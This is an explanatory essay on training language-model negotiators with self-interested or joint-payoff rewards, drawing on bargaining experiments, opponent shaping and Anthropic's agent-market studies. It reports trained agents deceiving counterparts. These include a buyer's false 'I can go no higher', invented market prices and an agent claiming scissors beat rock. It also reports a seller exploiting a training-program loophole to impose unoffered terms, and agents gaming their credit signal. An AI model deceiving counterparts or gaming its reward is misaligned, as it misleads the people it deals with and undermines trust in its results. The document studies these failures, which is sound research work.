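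The most visible change was in the seller's first message. The 31B seller trained at triple the learning rate named concrete terms there in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26%, and typically proposed about two thirds of the contract. If the buyer had accepted these opening terms, the seller would have scored 0.757, which is 0.135 more than it scored in the final deals. A full opening package can help the two sides find trades, but it can also anchor the talks near the seller's ideal. Tabacof and Joglekar chose this measure after seeing the results and do not claim that the opening caused the gains. The 4.5B seller improved the most overall but opened this way in only about a fifth of its negotiations.

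### A buyer that learned to hold out

In price bargaining, a joint-payoff term can reward only closing the deal. Self-interested training already rewards closing to some extent, because a negotiator that fails to agree gets nothing. Liu and colleagues show how much effect this incentive has.

They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer against a frozen copy of the same model as the seller. With budget B, seller's cost C and final price P, the reward for a deal is

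R = (B − P) ÷ |B − C|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Walking away or running out of turns earns 0. Proposing a price above the budget, or breaking the message format, ends the conversation with a reward of −1. A losing deal thus scores below a walk-away, a distinction that was missing from the reward of Bergemann and colleagues. Before training, the buyer went over budget in about 10% of test negotiations. Afterwards it almost never did.

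The buyer's behaviour passed through four phases in 60 rounds of updates.

- In the first 12 rounds, it stopped opening near its budget and learned that a very low first offer leads to a lower price.
- From round 12 to round 20, it overdid this. Sellers refused, conversations dragged on and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point. The average reward stalled, because the occasional excellent deal only made up for the failures.
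- From round 20 to round 30, it raised its first offers slightly and more sellers agreed.
- From round 30 onwards, its first offers fell again, but this time agreement stayed at about 90%. The conversations became longer as the buyer worked the price down.

The recovery after round 20 did not require rewarding the buyer for the seller's payoff, because failed sales lowered the buyer's own payoff enough to curb its excessive demands. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to growing skill at persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned exactly how much this particular seller would tolerate. Tests against other sellers bear on which explanation is right.

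The following shares are calculated from the published agreement rates and buyer payoffs. The gain available on each product counts as 100%, so the agreement rate equals the pair's joint payoff.

| Buyer | Seller | Deals, and joint payoff | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | As in training | 73% | 18% | 56% |
| Trained | As in training | 92% | 77% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | As in training | 92% | 40% | 52% |
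| Trained | GPT-5.4 | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 18% | 73% |

The buyer closed more deals than before and took most of the gain when it faced the kind of seller it trained with. The joint payoff rose from 73% to 92%, but the seller's share fell from 56% to 15%. Adding a joint-payoff term to the reward could have raised the joint payoff by at most another 8 percentage points.

The trained buyer still earned its client more than twice as much as a GPT-5.4 buyer did when the seller was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model it had not trained against. At least part of what it learned therefore carries over to other sellers. But it lost a quarter of the sales, whereas the GPT-5.4 buyer lost fewer than one in ten, and the buyer and seller together did worse as a result.

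A mixed reward would reverse the ranking of these two buyers if its weight λ were above 0.58. The trained buyer's reward against GPT-5.4 is 0.408 + 0.342λ, and the GPT-5.4 buyer's is 0.182 + 0.732λ. Above that weight, a trainer would prefer the GPT-5.4 buyer because it closes more sales, even though its client keeps less than half as much as the trained buyer's client.

### Price training in a smaller model

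The 4B model in the SocialRL experiments could not learn to haggle on Craigslist from its own payoff alone. It almost never opened below its target price, so reinforcement learning had almost no low offers to reinforce. After the model was first trained to imitate example negotiations, 71% of its openings were below target. Reinforcement learning on the buyer's share of the price range then raised this to 78% and slowed the model's later concessions. Liu and colleagues' larger model learned to open below its target without any examples.

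Training the 4B model to haggle over price did not teach it to make trades. After training as a buyer in Marketplace, another price game, the model did much better in that game and on Craigslist, but its score in the job interview fell from 0.479 to 0.371. A version trained on the job interview improved slightly in Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo. Both versions were rewarded only for their own payoff, so the difference came from the game they were trained on. Training only on price includes no cases in which giving the partner something useful brings a better deal in return.

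### False claims and loopholes

An own-payoff reward penalizes a false claim only if the claim loses the model a deal. In one conversation from Liu and colleagues' study, the trained buyer negotiates for a beauty product listed at $70 and may spend up to $56. It offers $10, then $25, then $30, and says, "I can go no higher." The seller accepts, although the claim is false and the buyer could have paid $26 more.

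On Craigslist, the SocialRL buyer learned to justify its offers by citing market prices, although the game gives it no market data, so some of these references are invented. The buyer picked up this habit during the imitation stage, before it was trained on its own payoff. The share of messages that mention market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6% in that stage. The later reinforcement learning did not penalize invented references, because the program scores only the price, not how the buyer obtained it. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes the fabrication as a limitation.

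A partial joint term may not solve this, because a buyer with λ below 1 still prefers a lower price and still gains from a convincing bluff. Penalising false statements directly would be more targeted, at least in a simulation where the program knows the buyer's real limit.

A model trained against a frozen partner can also easily learn tricks that work only against that partner. Tabacof and Joglekar trained another 2.3B seller at ten times the ordinary learning rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, while for the other 2.3B sellers this difference was at most 0.079. The training buyers were also GPT models, but with only one test buyer from each company, the experiment can't show whether the seller had adapted to GPT models in general or just happened to do well against Terra.

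The deals show no sign of better trading. In scenarios where both the trained seller and its untrained version closed a deal, training gained the seller 0.105 and lost the buyers the same amount. Fragments of commands leaked into 91.6% of the trained seller's messages. In negotiations that failed, it kept making counteroffers without conceding anything.

It also seems to have found a loophole in the training program, which applied any terms that the seller attached to its acceptance. The seller could therefore "accept" a contract that the buyer had never offered, and the buyer could not object because the negotiation was already over. The test program ignored such terms, but this seller still attached them to 56% of its closing acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers. A reward for the joint payoff would have made the trick less profitable whenever the extra terms hurt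 the buyer, but fixing the program removes the loophole.

### When self-interest costs both sides

A negotiator trained only on its own payoff can learn to find better trades if those trades also benefit it and it can learn about them from its partner. Both conditions held in the Deal or No Deal training, where the partner readily disclosed its preferences. The partner must also be willing to refuse, because a selfish negotiator has no reason to look for a trade if its partner accepts anything, as was the case with the standard agent of Chawla and colleagues.

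But a partner's willingness to refuse also creates the main risk. As in the earlier game with 40 points to divide, a negotiator can raise its own average payoff by making demands that the partner sometimes refuses, and that payoff doesn't include the partner's losses.

In SocialRL's calendar game, for example, the model arranges a meeting for a client whose preferred times conflict with the other person's. Its reward is how good the chosen slot is for the client, from 0 for the worst feasible slot to 1 for the best. Training raised the share of games that ended in the client's favourite slot from 16% to 38%, but reduced the share that ended in any meeting from 92% to 74%. The pre-training figures come from a model already trained on Marketplace. SocialRL does not report the other person's payoff. If the two people's preferences are exactly opposed, every meeting has the same joint payoff,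 so the joint payoff fell by about a fifth while the client did better.

Tabacof and Joglekar, Jiang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all trained their models against partners that were not learning and so never became tougher in response. If both sides learn to hold out, they can lose deals that either would have accepted.

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple version in 1983. A buyer and a seller each have a private limit, equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Each names one price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer with limit b offers

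(2 ÷ 3) × b + $8.33

and a seller with limit s asks

(2 ÷ 3) × s + $25.

A buyer with a limit of $70 therefore offers $55, and a seller with a limit of $50 asks for $58.33. They don't trade, although a sale would have been worth $20 to the pair. A buyer and a seller trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's.

If both sides instead receive the mixed reward x + λy, the same kind of calculation gives a smallest gap of

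$50 × (1 − λ) ÷ (2 + λ).

| λ for both sides | Smallest gap at which they trade | Worthwhile deals lost | Joint value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25 | 44% | 16% |
| 0.25 | $16.67 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.5 | $10 | 19% | 3% |
| 1 | $0 | 0% | 0% |

Self-interested negotiators miss nearly half of the worthwhile deals here, but those are the small ones, so the pair loses only 16% of the value. Even a modest λ recovers more than half of that loss. The exact figures will not carry over to language models, because they can exchange many messages, which may help them avoid such failures or give them more opportunities to bluff.

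In this game, the mixed reward at λ = 0.5 raises each side's average payoff from $7.03 to $8.10 per encounter, because both make softer offers and split the extra value equally. A negotiator therefore doesn't have to sacrifice its own payoff, as it does in the one-offer game with 40 points. The gain depends on both sides having the mixed reward.

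## Cooperatively trained negotiators facing self-interested partners

If only the buyer in that game has the mixed reward, at λ = 0.5, and a self-interested seller has adapted to it, the buyer offers (2 ÷ 3) × b + $19.05. The buyer's offer is $10.72 higher than before, and the seller's asking price is $3.57 higher.

| Who has λ = 0.5 | Buyer's average payoff | Seller's average payoff | Joint payoff |
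|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |
| Both | $8.10 | $8.10 | $16.20 |
| Buyer only | $5.25 | $10.50 | $15.74 |

The pair still does better than two self-interested negotiators because it completes more of the worthwhile sales, but the seller gains and the buyer loses. A buyer with a limit of $20 even offers about $32, more than the item is worth to it.

The game treats buyers and sellers alike, so the table also shows which negotiator a client should send. Against a self-interested opponent, a self-interested negotiator earns $7.03 and a cooperative one earns $5.25. Against a cooperative opponent, they earn $10.50 and $8.10 respectively. The choice of reward is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each client does better with a self-interested negotiator whatever the other client sends, but both do better if both send cooperative negotiators than if both send self-interested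 ones.

Training can hide this problem. If both sides receive the joint reward, a partner uses what it learns about the model's priorities only to raise the total, so the model is never trained on a dialogue in which disclosure or generosity hurts it. A self-interested partner can benefit from both, as selfish agents did when paired with fair ones in Chawla and colleagues' work, and as a self-interested newcomer did in Cao and colleagues' mixed communities.

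### Generosity and reciprocity

A joint-payoff term rewards generosity whatever the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, an agent with λ above 2/3 cooperates even with a partner that always defects. Over ten rounds, the agent earns nothing and the partner earns 50.

Reciprocity makes cooperation depend on how the partner behaves. The best-known reciprocal strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against a constant defector it loses the first round and earns 9 points over ten rounds, while the defector earns 14. A partner that cooperates throughout earns 30, so even a self-interested partner has a reason to cooperate. (It can still get 32 by defecting in the last round, when retaliation is no longer possible.)

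No fixed λ produces this behaviour by itself, because λ gives the partner's points the same weight whether the partner has just cooperated or cheated. The agent has to learn from repeated play to make its cooperation depend on what the partner does, and ordinary training often fails to teach this.

### Trust-and-Split

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player has a rock-paper-scissors hand that the other can't see. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so they need to talk to find out who should have the coins.

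Each player sends one message, then both say at the same time how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. It then reveals the hands and requests, so a player can respond to a lie or a greedy request in the next round.

If two players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five. The player with the winning hand earns 50 points and the other earns 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, its partner gets all ten coins and earns 100 points. Each player holds the winning hand half the time on average, so each can expect 50 points per round this way.

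When the player with the losing hand gives up the coins, it loses 5 points and its partner gains 50, so giving them up raises a mixed reward whenever λ, the weight on the partner's points, is above 0.1. The partner with the winning hand asks for all ten coins whether it is cooperative or greedy. Any fixed weight large enough to produce cooperation in this game therefore also rewards giving coins to a partner that never gives up coins in return.

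Piche and colleagues first trained several open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own payoffs, using self-play and a version of GRPO adapted to multi-round games. They also tested two other games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and its moves relabelled A and B to make it harder to recognise. The other was Split No-Comm, in which players can see each other's values and divide three types of item without exchanging messages.

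All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins, so honesty alone did not produce a good trade.

Neither self-play nor the chance to retaliate prevented this greed. In self-play, greed lowers the two copies' average score, but training reinforces each copy's words based only on that copy's payoff. Early in training, a partner probably doesn't retaliate consistently, so asking for more coins appears to carry no penalty. Once both players are greedy, neither gains by being the only one to give coins away.

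The result may not carry over to ordinary negotiations, because neither player in Trust-and-Split can refuse a division. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to moderate its demands when sellers walked away, but a greedy player in Trust-and-Split always gets at least half the coins.

### A weight that changes with the partner's behaviour

Piche and colleagues then adapted an existing algorithm, Advantage Alignment, to language models. It belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its own actions affect what its partner learns. An earlier method, LOLA, models the partner's learning explicitly, but the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model.

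Advantage Alignment changes only how much credit each move receives. Let A be the agent's own advantage in a round, meaning how much better it did from that round on than in comparable games, and let B be the partner's advantage. The credit for the agent's move in round t is

A_t + βγ × B_t × (γA_(t−1) + γ²A_(t−2) + …)

The first term is the usual credit for the agent's own payoff. In the second term, β sets the strength of the method, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives recent rounds more weight. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far.

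The factor multiplying B_t can be read as an effective λ, a mixing weight that changes from round to round. If β = 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent had an advantage of +1 in each of the two previous rounds, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the effective λ is 0.9 × 1.71, or about 1.54. If both advantages were −1, the effective λ would be about −1.54.

Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. After two good rounds, the move's credit is −1 + 1.54 × 2 = 2.08, so training makes it more likely. After two bad rounds, the credit is −4.08, so training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to cooperate in return if the earlier rounds went well because the partner cooperated, and to retaliate if they went badly because the partner was greedy.

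The method assumes that the partner is more likely to choose moves from which it expects more future payoff. When the agent returns good treatment, cooperative moves become more valuable to a self-interested partner, so it learns to make them.

In the first round the bracket is empty, so only the agent's own payoff counts. The agent can still learn to open generously, because its own advantage includes discounted payoffs from later rounds, when the partner may reciprocate.

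### Comparing games with the same hands

The advantages are hard to calculate because ordinary GRPO compares several attempts that start from the same point, and after one round of Trust-and-Split each game has a different history. Generating eight continuations from every point would require more than a billion games by the tenth round.

Piche and colleagues instead group games that use the same random seed and therefore deal the same hands. For a given round, they take the discounted payoff from that round onwards and subtract the average for the other games in the group:

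A = own discounted payoff − average of the other games in the group

The baseline keeps players from being credited for lucky hands. In Trust-and-Split, agents averaged 41.3 points with the baseline and 27.0 without it, the latter close to the greedy score.

Unlike the version of GRPO described earlier, this one does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards matters. Doubling every payoff doubles the first term of the credit but quadruples the second, because the second multiplies two advantages. This changes the relative weight of the two terms as much as doubling β would. Piche and colleagues divide the payoffs by a fixed constant, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the other games, and set β between 0.5 and 2 depending on the game.

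A large β creates a loophole. When an agent has done badly and its move also hurts its partner, the two negative numbers multiply to give a positive credit. Piche and colleagues found that agents could earn this credit by doing badly themselves, so they used the smallest β that reliably led agents away from greedy behavior.

Training also paired the current model with an earlier version of itself in half of the games. This made the most difference in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without earlier versions as partners became greedy. Pairing with earlier versions did not prevent greed on its own, since every run with β = 0 became greedy.

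### Scores with cooperative and greedy partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on the sum of both players' payoffs (λ = 1) to obtain cooperative agents for comparison. The next table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with eight training runs for each kind of agent.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
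| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Joint payoff | Joint payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Joint payoff | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

The joint reward worked almost perfectly when both agents had it. But with a self-interested partner, an agent with the joint reward earned 10 points less than a self-interested agent would have.

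The game's rules explain only part of that loss. An agent that gives away the coins with the losing hand and asks for all ten with the winning hand should average 25 points against a greedy partner, but the joint-payoff agents averaged 17.5. They may have misread an unfamiliar partner or conceded even when they valued the coins more, but the scores don't show which.

The greedy partner earned 50.6 points, barely more than the 49.9 for two joint-payoff agents. A few extra coins worth 1 point each are a small incentive to be greedy, but self-interested training still led to a much worse result for both sides.

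Agents trained with Advantage Alignment avoided most of the loss against greedy partners but, on average, created less value with each other than joint-payoff agents did. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5 points with their copies, the other six averaged about 46 out of 50.

The failed runs may also explain why joint-payoff agents appear to be exploited in the last row. If the two greedy runs scored 50.6 to 17.5, as self-interested agents do, the other six averaged roughly 43 to 44. In that case, the successful runs did not exploit cooperative partners in Trust-and-Split.

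The Advantage Alignment agents probably exploited a scripted partner that always cooperated in Split No-Comm. They earned 134 points and their partner earned 102.7, while two fully cooperative players can earn 127.5 each. The same correction for two failed runs gives about 131 and 114. Reciprocity gives a partner a reason to cooperate, but it does little to protect a partner that never retaliates.

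### Training a new partner to exploit the agent

A greedy agent trained elsewhere is a fairly weak test because it has not learned this opponent's weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore froze an opponent and trained a new agent against it, rewarding the new agent for its own payoff.

The new agent began to profit at the expense of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, after about 50 training steps. In some games it claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have given it the winning hand, and the much larger model accepted this. The agent could also exploit GPT-5 nano, though that experiment had only one run. Both opponents used low reasoning effort, so they might have caught the lie with more reasoning.

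The new agent learned to cooperate when trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. This is the best evidence for the method because the new agent had the same self-interested reward and every opportunity to find a weakness in the frozen agent.

Instructions alone worked less well. A model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the two coin and item games, even though the prompts explained what cooperating and defecting meant in those games.

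Advantage Alignment has so far worked only with models from the Qwen-2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues reused the Qwen settings for Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down. Training also requires the partner's payoffs, though the finished agent does not need them.

To punish a partner's lie, the agent needs later rounds and reliable information about earlier ones. A buyer who purchases one car may never meet the seller again and may never learn whether the seller really cared about the delivery date. The buyer can still stop making concessions within the same conversation, but it cannot punish a lie it discovers after signing.

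### Agreeing on a goal and punishing departures

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) model clients who each choose an agent to send by submitting a learning algorithm. The agents keep learning while they interact. A pair of algorithms is a "learning equilibrium" if neither client can gain by switching alone. Clifton and Riché want an equilibrium that also maximises a welfare function, such as the sum of both sides' payoffs or the Nash product.

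The method is called learning tit-for-tat. In the experiments, the agent trains a cooperative policy on the joint payoff and a separate punishment policy on the negative of the partner's payoff. The joint payoff thus determines what counts as cooperation, and the punishment policy protects the agent.

The agent sees only what its partner does, and a partner that is still learning makes mistakes. The agent therefore compares two explanations of the partner's actions. The first is that the partner is learning to maximise the joint payoff and sometimes explores at random, while the second allows almost any behaviour. If the second explanation fits reliably better, the agent punishes the partner for one episode and announces the punishment, which keeps the partner from mistaking it for a defection.

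"Reliably" depends on a threshold q, which the experiments set to 0.95. The agent resamples its recent data many times and punishes only if the cooperative explanation fits worse in at least a fraction q of the samples. Raising q reduces unjust punishments but lets a careful partner cheat more before the agent responds.

Clifton and Riché tested small neural networks in the prisoner's dilemma and in Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but a player loses 2 points when the other player takes their coin, so a player with λ below 0.5 still gains from taking the other's coins. Two learning tit-for-tat agents reached the best joint payoff in both games. Clifton and Riché also built an opponent that had access to the agents' test for defection and defected whenever it predicted that it would escape detection. This opponent also ended up cooperating, apparently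 because it learned to predict punishment.

To apply this to negotiation, the clients would have to agree on more than maximising the joint payoff. Two agents that both maximise it could still disagree about a sale price, and one could treat the other's reasonable demand as a defection. Agreeing to maximise the Nash product would settle the price. The clients would also have to agree on what cooperative learning looks like, or the test would flag a cooperative partner that learns in an unfamiliar way.

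In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché also consider "perfect policy monitoring", in which agents can check each other's policies directly. Companies that deploy competing negotiators might be reluctant to allow this.

Persistent punishment may also undermine the punisher's own interests, as Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. This is a minor problem in Trust-and-Split, where an agent punishes by asking for more coins, which also earns it a little. But a policy trained only to lower the partner's payoff isn't rewarded for protecting its own, so in a negotiation it might refuse a good deal just to deny it to the other side.

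### Contracts and mediators

Another response to exploitation is to change the game so that self-interested agents have a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) does this with contracts and mediation, without changing the agents' rewards.

A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator gives the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting. So at λ = 0, cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does.

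A mediator plays on behalf of players who choose to delegate to it. It can cooperate when both delegate and defect when only one does. If both delegate, each earns 3. If one defects instead of delegating, that player earns only 1, because the mediator also defects. Delegating is never worse than defecting, so a player needs to trust only the mediator and not the other player.

In Trust-and-Split, an ordinary self-interested agent failed to learn the trade. A contract could turn that trade into a sale by letting the player with the winning hand buy its partner's five coins. The coins are worth 5 points to the seller and 50 to the buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off.

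The advantage of both methods over a joint reward is that a client does not have to send a generous negotiator and hope the other side's is generous too. But both require someone to verify what happened and enforce the terms. This is easy when the moves are "cooperate" and "defect", and harder when a contract depends on whether a seller told the truth about its priorities. Neither method helps the two sides discover a trade they have not thought of.

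### The person represented

When a language model trades for a client, rewarding it for the other side's payoff encourages it to give away what belongs to the client. Anthropic's *Project Deal* gave clients some say in this by asking them beforehand how their agents should negotiate.

In the December 2025 experiment, 69 employees each had a $100 budget, and Claude agents bought and sold their belongings without checking back with them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, some people asked for a friendly approach and others for hard bargaining, but these instructions barely affected the results. Aggressive sellers got higher prices only because they started with higher asking prices.

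The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, two of which mixed Claude Opus 4.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For items that sold in more than one version, an Opus seller on average got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

Clients chose the instructions themselves, so people who asked for a friendly agent may have differed in other ways from those who asked for a tough one. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) avoided that problem by rerunning the same markets with different models and instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about their taste. An agent then traded on their behalf. In the reruns, some agents had instructions to be ruthless, while others were also told to make sure everyone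 left with a book.

The choice of model again affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. This is reassuring for a client who wants a considerate agent, but it applies to instructions given to a model that has already been trained. It is little evidence about the effects of training on the joint payoff, which made Piche and colleagues' agents easy to exploit.

Anthropic also measured how well the agents knew their clients' preferences. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat, and found that missing information about the participants limited the market's performance more than poor trading did.

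An agent this unsure of what its client wants can be generous by accident. It may give up a book it thinks the client doesn't want, when the client would have preferred that book to the one they received.

### Does the client have to consent?

The case for requiring consent is that the client loses money and may be unable to tell. At λ = 1, an agent will give up $10 of its client's money whenever doing so gains the other side more than $10. A client who reads the final contract sees an acceptable price and cannot tell that a better one was available. The participants in Project Deal did not notice when a weaker model cost them money, and a hidden mixing weight would be no easier to notice. People generally expect a lawyer or broker they hire to be on their side, and a client might reasonably expect the same of software.

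However, few clients want their agent to gain every possible dollar by any means. Many would happily let a stranger have something they don't need, and a client who expects to deal with the same supplier next year may prefer to leave the supplier satisfied. An agent that asks permission for every small courtesy would also be tiresome to use. Requiring consent separately from each client may also leave both worse off. In the price game at the start of this section, two clients earn more when both negotiators have λ = 0.5, but each is tempted to withhold consent and send a self-interested negotiator, so both may end up with $7.03 instead of $8.10.

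That last argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the other side having the same reward. A developer that trains its negotiator at λ = 0.5 cannot promise the client that an opponent from another company will have that reward. If the opponent is self-interested and adapts, the client gets $5.25. The client has a better reason to expect something in return when there is reciprocity, an enforceable agreement or a contract.

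A very small λ breaks ties in the other side's favour and barely worsens the client's deal, provided that the agent knows what the client wants. It seems fair to make that the default and tell clients about it. A larger λ can worsen the deal much more, so clients should be able to decide whether to use one. A developer could ask how much worse a deal the client would accept for the other side's benefit, and whether that depends on who the other side is. Asking whether the agent should be "friendly" or "tough" is less useful, since a friendly tone can go with a firm price.
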